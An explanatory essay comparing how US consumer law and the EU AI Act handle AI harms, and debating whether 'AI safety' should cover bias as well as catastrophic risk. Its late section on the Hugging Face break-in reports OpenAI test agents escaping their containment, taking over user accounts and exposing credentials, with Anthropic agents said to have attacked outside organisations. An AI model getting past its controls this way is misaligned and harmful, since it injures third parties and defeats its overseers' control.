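Unlike most testing institutes, consumer authorities can force a company to hand over evidence. The FTC can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. It can also make a company change its practices, as it did with Rite Aid.

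Consumer-protection authorities often act late. Rite Aid scanned customers for eight years, and the FTC issued its order more than three years after the scanning stopped. Unfairness law covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC can in principle act earlier, but its lawyers find it much easier to persuade a judge with a customer who has been harmed or a false advertisement than with an estimate of what a model might do in the future.

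Penalties can also be out of proportion to the harm. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation and describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. The total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if a judge counted each incident as one violation, but $2.5 billion if the judge counted each of a million Californians who had read a misleading promise about safety. In the second case, the penalty would depend far more on how many people saw the promise than on how dangerous the agents were.

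Defenders of this approach come from both American parties. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued in 2024 that the law contains no exemption for AI. President Trump, who has called fears about AI a hoax, has said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies for any harm they cause, according to BNN Bloomberg. The approach's obvious advantage is speed. The eight attorneys general "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules" (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

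Defenders can also point to the effects of a successful case on other companies. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over young people's use of Facebook and Instagram, and to stronger child-safety measures. Fortune reports that the measures didn't bind the rest of the industry, but that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that has accepted an expensive rule has good reason to want its rivals to follow it. OpenAI likewise asks for industry-wide policies, which is a fair criticism of lawsuits against one company at a time.

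Ferguson's more principled defence is that the law shouldn't punish a company for what somebody might do with its tool. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving customers the means to produce fake product reviews. Ferguson, then in the minority, dissented, arguing that a general-purpose tool isn't illegal merely because a fraudster could use it. In December 2025, when he was chairman, the FTC cancelled the order against Rytr. The law hadn't changed in between, so what the FTC counts as harm also depends on who runs it.

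His argument is persuasive for fake reviews, because shoppers lose only a little money and the FTC can go after whoever posted them. It is much less persuasive for a model that could help someone release a pathogen, because thousands of people might die before anyone could prove harm, and refunds and court orders can't reverse deaths.

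## How does the EU AI Act combine both kinds of risk?

Unlike American consumer law, most of the EU AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone has been hurt. It has two largely separate sets of rules. One covers uses of AI and gets stricter as the use becomes more dangerous to health, safety or rights, so it addresses harms such as biased hiring software. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models, however they are used, and addresses risks such as help with biological weapons. But lawmakers also wrote fundamental rights into the second set, and people have argued ever since about what model developers have to do about them.

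### Rules for uses

The Act's strictest rules are bans. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists bans on manipulative or exploitative techniques, social scoring, software that reads emotions in workplaces and schools, untargeted scraping of facial images, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. None of these practices threatens humanity's survival. A manager who uses a camera to monitor employees' emotions breaks the law even if the software is always accurate.

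High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. Some are safety components of products that already had their own EU rules, such as medical devices. Others are used for sensitive purposes, including education, employment, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts. Lower-risk systems, such as most chatbots, are subject only to transparency rules. The Act mostly leaves all other systems alone.

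Some organisations must also assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before they start using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* places this duty on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt. The duty also doesn't apply to a supermarket chain that uses software to choose its staff, although the Act classes hiring as high-risk.

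The assessment must contain six things. The right-hand column imagines a council that plans to score applications for housing support.

| Required content | What the council might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The software scores each application and a caseworker decides |
| How long and how often it will use it | Every working day for two years |
| The groups of people it is likely to affect | All applicants, including those who write in a minority language |
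| The specific risks of harm to those groups | Wrong refusals, followed by rent arrears and eviction |
| How people will oversee it | The caseworker sees the reasons for a score and can overrule it |
| What happens if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager can switch the software off, and applicants can complain to her |

The local council sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard form. Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval or consult applicants, though the Council of Europe's voluntary method does require consultation. In similar cases, the local council may reuse an earlier assessment or one that the software company wrote.

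A form like this could have revealed that the Dutch childcare-benefits model used nationality data, but it might well have omitted the huge debts that followed, because officials could have listed only the harms that came directly from the score.

### Rules for models

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

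Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computing power. The number of operations roughly indicates how capable a model is, but it doesn't indicate whether the model treats women and men alike.

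Developers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and hacking.

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this, so independent experts wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that every developer who signs it must assess.

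| Specified risk | What the developer must look for |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes such attacks or accidents much easier or worse |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether it enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on power grids |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether it could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

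Testing institutes usually study the first three. Harmful manipulation is partly a democratic harm. According to the chapter, it could also undermine fundamental rights, for example if somebody exploits people because of a protected characteristic.

To identify any other systemic risks, the developer first lists possible ones, based on the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition. The chapter's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The developer then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. For those, as for the four, it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process.

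A developer can easily drop a rights risk partway through its assessment. Suppose a model gives worse career advice to people who write in a regional dialect. The developer would list this under fundamental rights. The problem could affect many people and would spread to every product built on the model. But if older and weaker models have the same fault, the developer can conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and stop assessing it, which it can't do for biological weapons.

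### Should bias have been on the compulsory list?

The dispute over this peaked in March 2025, when the experts published their third draft. The draft had one list of risks that developers must assess and another, in an appendix, of risks for "potential consideration". The appendix included discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights group's European office, objected to the draft within days. *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, followed. It called for child abuse material, intimate images and risks to rights to be restored to the main types of systemic risk. Its 16 signatories included the children's charity 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society.

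The drafters argued that the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" mean that the advanced capabilities must cause the risk. CDT replied that this adds a second requirement for a model that has already crossed the Act's threshold. It pointed out that the Act's recitals give harmful bias and loss of privacy as examples, and that under the Act, risk is expected to grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Some politicians who had negotiated the law also complained to Virkkunen, and the joint letter cites them as confirming that the definition needs no further narrowing.

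The wording mostly supports the drafters' reading. Under the definition, a model's reach is one reason a risk can have a large impact, but the risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities. A politician's letter written after the vote is also weak evidence of what a law means. But it would be odd for lawmakers to name fundamental rights in the definition if hardly any risk to those rights could meet it.

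CDT also argued that bias can meet the drafters' test. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against people who use it. If that result holds generally, this kind of bias gets worse as models improve. A strict reader could object that a risk that grows with capability isn't *specific* to the best models. But the drafters included manipulation among the compulsory risks, and it arguably isn't specific to the best models either, since scammers can manipulate people with ordinary software.

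They also had a more practical argument. According to CDT, the draft acknowledged that the optional risks were serious but said that other rules deal with them better, such as the Act's own rules on how AI is used, data protection law and the Digital Services Act. This seems sensible at first, because the harm happens where a system is used, such as when a bank uses lending software to refuse someone a loan.

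CDT's reply, the strongest part of its case, is that many products built on a powerful model aren't high-risk under the Act, so the stricter duties never apply to them. When those duties do apply, the company that makes the product only has to address risks it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving adequate information, and it may be unable to change the underlying model. Under the draft, the model's developer wouldn't have had to tell that company what steps the developer had taken to detect bias. The Digital Services Act doesn't close the gap, because its duty to assess risks to rights covers only very large platforms and search engines.

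Another of the chairs' reasons, quoted in the joint letter, was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks many companies already used. The letter's signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks the chairs cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child abuse images. Building on existing practice makes companies more likely to sign, but that practice is a poor guide to which harms matter. The signatories suspected that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the Code and win signatures.

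The companies' best-known public objections concerned innovation, transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI code, complaining that the rules hold back innovation and that Europe is on "the wrong path", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful.

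*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 other signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the smaller ones may not have accepted the safety chapter, which is optional for companies without a systemic-risk model. Meta, which did not sign, must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance in some other way.

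The final Code was a partial win for the rights groups. Developers now have to draw on a list of example risks that includes discrimination and privacy. The list also includes the environment, which CDT said the third draft had left out altogether. But the drafters kept the test that lets a developer decide that none of these risks is systemic. A company may therefore have to report a serious breach of fundamental rights under the Act's duty to report incidents, without having tested for it beforehand.

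The weakness of this compromise showed within months. xAI signed the safety chapter in the summer of 2025, and in late December its chatbot Grok was editing photographs to undress women for anyone who asked. The Code included sexual images of this kind among its examples, but they were not one of the four risks xAI had to assess in full.

### What applies when

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

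| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, including the Article 27 assessment |
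| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

The Omnibus postponed the rules on sensitive uses by 16 months and those on products by a year, but left the model rules on schedule. The delay also affects the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, because the EU has promised to apply that treaty to private companies through the AI Act.

Many governments weren't ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact for the Act, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission had a head start on models, but its AI Office began enforcement with only 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

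### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data had to supply them and explain how they were complying with copyright law.

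After OpenAI and Anthropic agents attacked outside organisations during tests that summer, the AI Office asked both companies on 6 November how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

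The Commission received the companies' answers on 24 November and had imposed no penalty by early December, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings would start that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

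It isn't certain that the Act applies, because it exempts research, and lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say this exemption covers testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the office won't apply the rules during tests, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

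Under that reading, the Commission could act on the Hugging Face attack, but developers would, strangely, have no legal duty to secure a test environment until something had got out of it.

Bloomberg's sources describe a better theory, that the companies failed to assess risk properly during their internal research. This theory fits Article 55, which covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Both companies also signed the Code, whose safety chapter recognises that developers should manage systemic risk before a model reaches the market. But the Code isn't law, and a court might still decide that the exemption takes precedence.

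### Does the Act favour extreme risks in practice?

The EU AI Act appears to cover both kinds of risk, but its duties apply at different times. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to question developers about loss of control over AI, while a bank whose software treats ethnic minorities unfairly has no duties under the Act's high-risk rules until December 2027.

But the model rules also cover less extreme risks. The AI Office's larger batch of requests was about copyright and training data. Its most prominent case concerns loss of control, but the harm so far is ordinary hacking. In an interview reported in dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen said that industry warnings about the end of humanity could be part of the marketing, and that for now the risks are mainly in cybersecurity. However, she worried that future models might help terrorists or people developing biological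 weapons.

The bans are stronger evidence against the idea. They were among the first parts of the Act to apply, and nearly all protect individuals from things companies or governments might do to them now. Breaking them also carries the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with €15 million or 3 per cent for a developer that breaks the model rules.

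The newest ban covers the kind of images Grok made. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office will enforce it, and that people can complain to them or go straight to court. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google's and Apple's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps.

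By the end of 2026, the Act applied most fully to the most powerful models and to the practices lawmakers found intolerable. A woman can now use it, for example, against the maker of an app that makes a fake nude image from her photograph. The Act applied least to the ordinary software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, where much of the discrimination that worries human-rights bodies takes place. Someone denied a loan through a bank's software because of their ethnicity has to rely on older equality and data protection law for at least another year.

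## Should one term cover every harm from AI?

The EU AI Act covers biased software and loss of control in one law, but under separate rules. People disagree about whether one term should cover both. The disagreement is partly about wording, but the choice of term influences whom ministers invite to meetings and which projects a safety fund will consider.

### The case for a broad term

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broadest of their three conceptions of AI safety, which includes any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They use conceptual engineering, which means working out what a word ought to mean given what people need it for, so they don't claim that everyone already uses the phrase this way. They think a good definition should explain why the research that everyone already calls AI safety belongs together, and should help to reduce harm.

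On the first point, they note that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods don't depend much on the size of the harm. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing them. A definition limited to future catastrophes would therefore exclude a lot of work that everyone regards as central.

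This argument is persuasive about techniques but less so about expertise. Someone who tests a model for bomb-making advice needs to know chemistry, while someone who studies biased lending needs loan records and some knowledge of discrimination law. Few people are good at both, even if the two faults have the same cause.

On the second point, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare two imaginary research communities. Members of the first choose projects and consult experts purely by how much harm they expect to prevent, while members of the second consider only catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would prevent more harm, because the second would automatically set aside some good projects. They also describe how the narrow definition keeps people out. If two papers reported much the same experiments on today's models, only the one that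 mentioned dangerous future systems would count as AI safety.

However, the first community wins the comparison almost by definition, since its members already choose on merit. Adopting a broad name wouldn't make real funders impartial or help them judge how likely extinction is. The comparison also considers only the harm one field prevents, but the total prevented by all fields matters more. Cardiologists prevent less illness than the medical profession as a whole, but that isn't a reason for them to treat broken legs. A narrow field does damage mainly if other fields are left short of money, or if ministers who want advice on AI invite only people from the narrow one. The argument for breadth is strongest in the second case, which is roughly what critics of the Bletchley summit complained about.

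Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Google made a somewhat similar change when it moved 90 per cent of an ethics group into its Trust and Safety team, as Albergotti (2024) mentions in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. Such a merger could spread the ethicists' ideas through the company or leave them ignored. Which happens depends on who runs the new team, and a better definition of AI safety won't decide that.

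Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, make a different case for breadth. Their *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate" and argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a model together with the people and organisations around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Dobbe later recommended a similar approach. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford where safety researchers talked with people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

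But someone could accept all of this and still care only about extinction. An engineer who fears a runaway system also has good reason to ask who can switch it off, whether managers read the alerts, and whether staff can object without losing their jobs. So the point about institutions supports broader methods more than a longer list of harms. To justify the longer list, Lazar and Nelson need a further premise. They give it in a passage that Albergotti quotes, where they write that people use unchecked technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy, and that safety includes protecting those values. People who prefer the narrow meaning can accept that technology is used this way without accepting that safety includes protecting those values.

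### Dilution and "woke AI"

Albergotti was writing in March 2024, shortly after Google's Gemini image generator had depicted America's founding fathers as Black. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, told him that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects that need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute recommended more precise language: "If you’re talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

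One fear is that a broad term could shift money toward harms that voters can already see and away from dangers that have no victims yet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it won't turn out to deserve more priority than other work.

Judging projects on their merits will be less neutral than it sounds if reviewers favour what they can measure. A reviewer can count the wrongful loan refusals that an audit of lending software prevents, but can't measure how much a theoretical paper lowers the chance of extinction. Funders could protect the harder-to-measure work with a reserved budget, whatever the word "safety" means.

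A broad term can also dilute attention to harms such as bias. The British institute began with a broad remit but later dropped bias, while loss of control stayed and became more prominent. This is only one case, and ministers had political reasons for the change, but it suggests that catastrophic risks don't always get less attention when the same term covers other harms.

Yudkowsky also guessed that people who work on bias were broadening the term to kill efforts to prevent extinction. He gives no evidence for this in the article, and Krueger's recollection that people afraid of extinction had themselves chosen a broad name, to look respectable, counts against it. Nelson told Albergotti that safety had always had a broad definition among academics and companies' trust and safety teams, and that the British were trying to narrow it. Her account is probably more accurate for the company teams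 than for the academics, since researchers who studied bias mostly didn't call their subject safety.

The other fear was political. Someone who attended a White House advisory committee meeting that week worried that if AI safety covered both content moderation and bioweapons, conservatives might dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Something like this happened the following year, when Howard Lutnick complained about censorship as he renamed the American institute.

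Even a narrow definition wouldn't have kept AI safety out of politics. JD Vance didn't exempt catastrophic risks when he complained about "hand-wringing", and President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax. Nelson argued at the time that concerns about teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers all had some support in both parties. Later events partly support her argument, because seven of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 had Republican attorneys general, and the suits were largely about harm to teenagers and other users. The term seems to have become controversial mostly because it covered the way companies make their models portray race and politics, not because it covered many harms.

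Albergotti's own argument is about workload. He asks readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. It would probably do all of them badly. This is a reason to divide the work among several agencies, but it doesn't show that each kind of harm needs its own term. Food safety and aviation safety are both called "safety", and nobody expects the same inspectors to handle both.

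### Wrongs that aren't harms

People who care about rights have their own reason to resist the broad term, because measuring safety by errors can leave out harms to rights. Suppose a council lets software decide which families get social housing, and the software makes fewer mistakes than the officials did. By that measure, the council has made things safer. But nobody voted to hand the decision to a machine, rejected families can't argue with anyone who understands the reasons, and a private company now has a say in who lives where.

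Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede much of this, since they place questions of power and justice largely outside AI safety. They add that transparency may be valuable even when it prevents no harm. They observe that safety researchers usually assume an outcome is harmful and measurable. A scholar who doubts that a number can capture fairness is therefore often working outside AI safety, even on their broad definition.

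Treating the loss of a say in decisions as just one more harm is a problem because people who add up harms can offset one against another. A thousand quicker decisions might then outweigh one family's lost appeal. A right of appeal is supposed to stop officials from making that tradeoff.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's more modest answer is that a project can belong to several fields at once, so research on appeals could count as both safety and justice. That seems right, but it means that even a government with a very broad AI safety policy still has to decide separately who may hand which decisions to a machine. Chen had a similar worry about Kamala Harris's London speech because he thought she still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

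### One word, several meanings

Victor Zhenyi Wang, writing for Tech Policy Press, describes AI safety as a *boundary object*, something that different groups can share but understand differently. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the idea in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in California. Amateur collectors and professional biologists there worked with the same specimens without agreeing on why the specimens mattered.

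Wang compares two American documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Nelson led, is a non-binding White House text from 2022. Its first principle is "Safe and Effective Systems", which Wang takes to mean limiting what data a system uses, having independent bodies audit AI companies, and preventing unintended harms such as discrimination when people use a system normally. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was mainly about stopping certain AI models from causing mass casualties or huge financial damage, including through malicious use.

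A model could pass one standard and fail the other. Hiring software that marks women down would violate the Blueprint but would not cause mass casualties. A chemistry assistant that treats all its users fairly might still help one of them make a weapon.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because even the Blueprint, which Nelson led, covers discrimination and privacy under separate principles among its five. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 despite its narrow focus, partly because it applied to the largest models whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

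A vague term can help people with different priorities form a coalition. According to Wang, the idea of safety in President Biden's 2023 executive order ranged from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity, so people who disagreed about which mattered most could all support the order. A trade unionist who fears spying on workers and a biologist who fears a pandemic might both want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, without first persuading each other. But grouping these concerns together also lets an opponent attack them all at once, as Trump did when he revoked the order.

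Vagueness hides conflict when the groups want incompatible things. A researcher who studies bias may want a company to publish its model so that outsiders can examine it, while someone who worries about pathogens wants it kept private. Both would call their policy the safe one. Wang's example is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They are mostly about competition, but officials can present them as safety measures because they limit who can build the most powerful systems. If the restrictions make the two countries more hostile, they might increase the danger of catastrophe as much as reduce it, and calling the policy "safety" makes that possibility harder to discuss.

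The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds "significant overlap" in the various groups' desire for beneficial outcomes from AI. That is weak common ground, because hardly anybody wants harmful outcomes. It would be more informative to ask how each group would spend the next million dollars, or what it would do with a model that one group wants to release and another doesn't.

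### Could ordinary harms add up to an existential one?

Some researchers have tried to connect people who study bias with people who fear extinction through an argument rather than a shared term. If everyday harms can build up into an existential catastrophe, the two groups may be looking at different stages of the same process.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as in the best-known thought experiment, where a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible gets rid of people because they might switch it off. An accumulative catastrophe comes from smaller disruptions that slowly weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

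Her illustration is a fictional scenario set in 2040, not a forecast. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Governments watch everyone, and fake material is so common that people can barely hold a rational public debate. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, riots follow, distrust makes it impossible to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

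The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is the last one, from a terrible collapse to a permanent one. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, pointing to COVID-19's disruption of economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly trouble can spread, but it's poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies recovered and the same global connections helped to deliver vaccines. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, which makes it hard to tell whether a society is close to one or going through a temporary decline.

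The trigger in her story, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the story depends partly on the kind of sudden event it was meant to do without.

Caring about ordinary harms because they might lead to catastrophe is also somewhat odd. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications. Someone denied a loan because of her ethnicity has a complaint whether or not her case brings civilisation closer to collapse. If people care about discrimination mainly as a route to catastrophe, cases that don't lead there will again come second.

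*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-wrote, makes an argument that does not depend on a trigger. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. You can buy a coffee because you earn money by doing useful work, and because farmers, drivers and baristas do the same. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, and also soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order.

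The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in most kinds of work.
2. Companies and governments that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't.
3. People lose their wages, and with them the influence that came from being needed.
4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in the others, for example because rich companies lobby for weaker rules.
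5. Eventually people can't get their influence back.

Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, and think it could plausibly lead to extinction. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but no longer control anything important. In the harsher one, they can't afford land or energy because machines use both more profitably.

This argument connects the camps better than Kasirzadeh's account does, because the loss of power is itself the harm, not just a step towards one. Unions and democracy groups already worry about workers who can't usefully strike and voters whom politicians can ignore. The argument also makes power central, which partly answers the rights advocates' objection.

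As evidence, the paper cites states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway, which has a lot of oil and a healthy democracy, fits the argument poorly but doesn't refute it, because it was a democracy before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest, because it assumes that people won't manage to stop the process while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a remedy in one area can shift the problem to another. For instance, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on a state that no longer depends on them. This is a good reason to use more than one remedy, but it doesn't show that several would fail together.

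Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this point against both papers, complaining that they describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with every feedback making things worse. He expects workers to organise, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in 1811–12 and American screenwriters did when they contested the use of AI in 2023. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

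Jedlička overstates the case a little. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, which they think a state with automated surveillance and police could shut down. The Luddites aren't an encouraging precedent either because, as he admits, the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived.

His point about differences between countries is better. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't. But countries with strong unions and generous welfare states have competed well enough for decades, although only against countries that also needed human workers. Nobody knows whether they could compete with one that didn't.

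### The break-in at Hugging Face

Critics of extinction talk have often contrasted its imaginary victims with the real victims of biased or careless software. An incident in July 2026 made that contrast harder to draw. OpenAI was testing how well several models with reduced safeguards could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models compromised parts of the company's own research systems, got out, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

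The breach exposed some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. OpenAI later confirmed that its agent had broken into four accounts at four services. Nairametrics' *OpenAI rogue agent breached customer at second tech firm during hacking spree* (2026) reports that one account belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that the agents had also taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts in May and used them to probe the site, although the researchers who discovered this found no evidence of a breach at that point.

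A person whose login details leaked has an ordinary privacy complaint, which a data protection authority can handle. But the leak happened because an AI system went beyond its instructions and got past the controls meant to contain it, as people worried about loss of control had predicted for years. The leak was therefore both a present harm and a small example of a harm that had been considered speculative.

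The breach also supports Lazar and Nelson's point about institutions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach. A better-behaved model, or somebody who understood the early signals, might have prevented the break-in. The outside reviewers couldn't say much about those earlier months because OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

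The incident helped produce agreement in Congress, which the vagueness of "safety" made possible. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the authorities order the shutdown of AI systems they consider a threat to public safety. People can support the bill without agreeing on whether it is meant to prevent stolen passwords or extinction, at least until an official has to decide what counts as a threat.

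The break-in is much weaker evidence about extinction itself. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the test problem. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

The lack of malice is less reassuring than it sounds, because the standard argument for extinction doesn't depend on malice. In that argument, a capable system such as the paperclip machine does terrible things because they help it reach a harmless goal. The break-in supports that premise on a small scale. But the argument also requires a system that could stay out of human control for long, defeat organised attempts to stop it, and have both the means and a reason to kill everyone. OpenAI deactivated its model, and the known victims lost data and control of their accounts. Anyone who thought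 in June that machines would never escape human control has good reason to reconsider, but there's no sound way to estimate the probability of human extinction from one break-in.

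## How does a broader agenda change priorities?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but a minister with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Her decision depends on both the facts and her decision rule, meaning which outcomes she counts and how she weighs them. Two officials who agree on every fact can therefore rank the same risks in opposite orders.

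### Three invented risks

All the figures in this example are invented.

- Risk A is a catastrophe with a 0.1 per cent chance per decade of killing all 8 billion people.
- Risk B is faulty AI in cars and hospitals, which kills 500 people a year, or 5,000 per decade.
- Risk C is software that wrongly refuses benefits to 200,000 people a year, or 2 million per decade, but kills nobody.

| Decision rule | First | Second | Third |
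|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | A | B | C |
| People wronged in the most likely decade | C | B | A |
| No rights violation may be traded away | C | A | B |
| Harm prevented per pound | B | C | A |

The engineers' formula multiplies likelihood by severity. For A, the official gets 0.001 × 8,000,000,000, or 8 million expected deaths per decade. B's figure is 5,000 and C's is zero, so A comes first, even though it has a 99.9 per cent chance of killing nobody.

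If she counts the people wronged in the most likely decade, the order reverses, with C wronging 2 million people, B 5,000 and A nobody. The order reverses only because she ignores unlikely outcomes, which few people would want the inspector of a nuclear power station to do. Killing someone through carelessness also wrongs them, so if she counted the *expected* number of people wronged, A would return to first place with 8 million.

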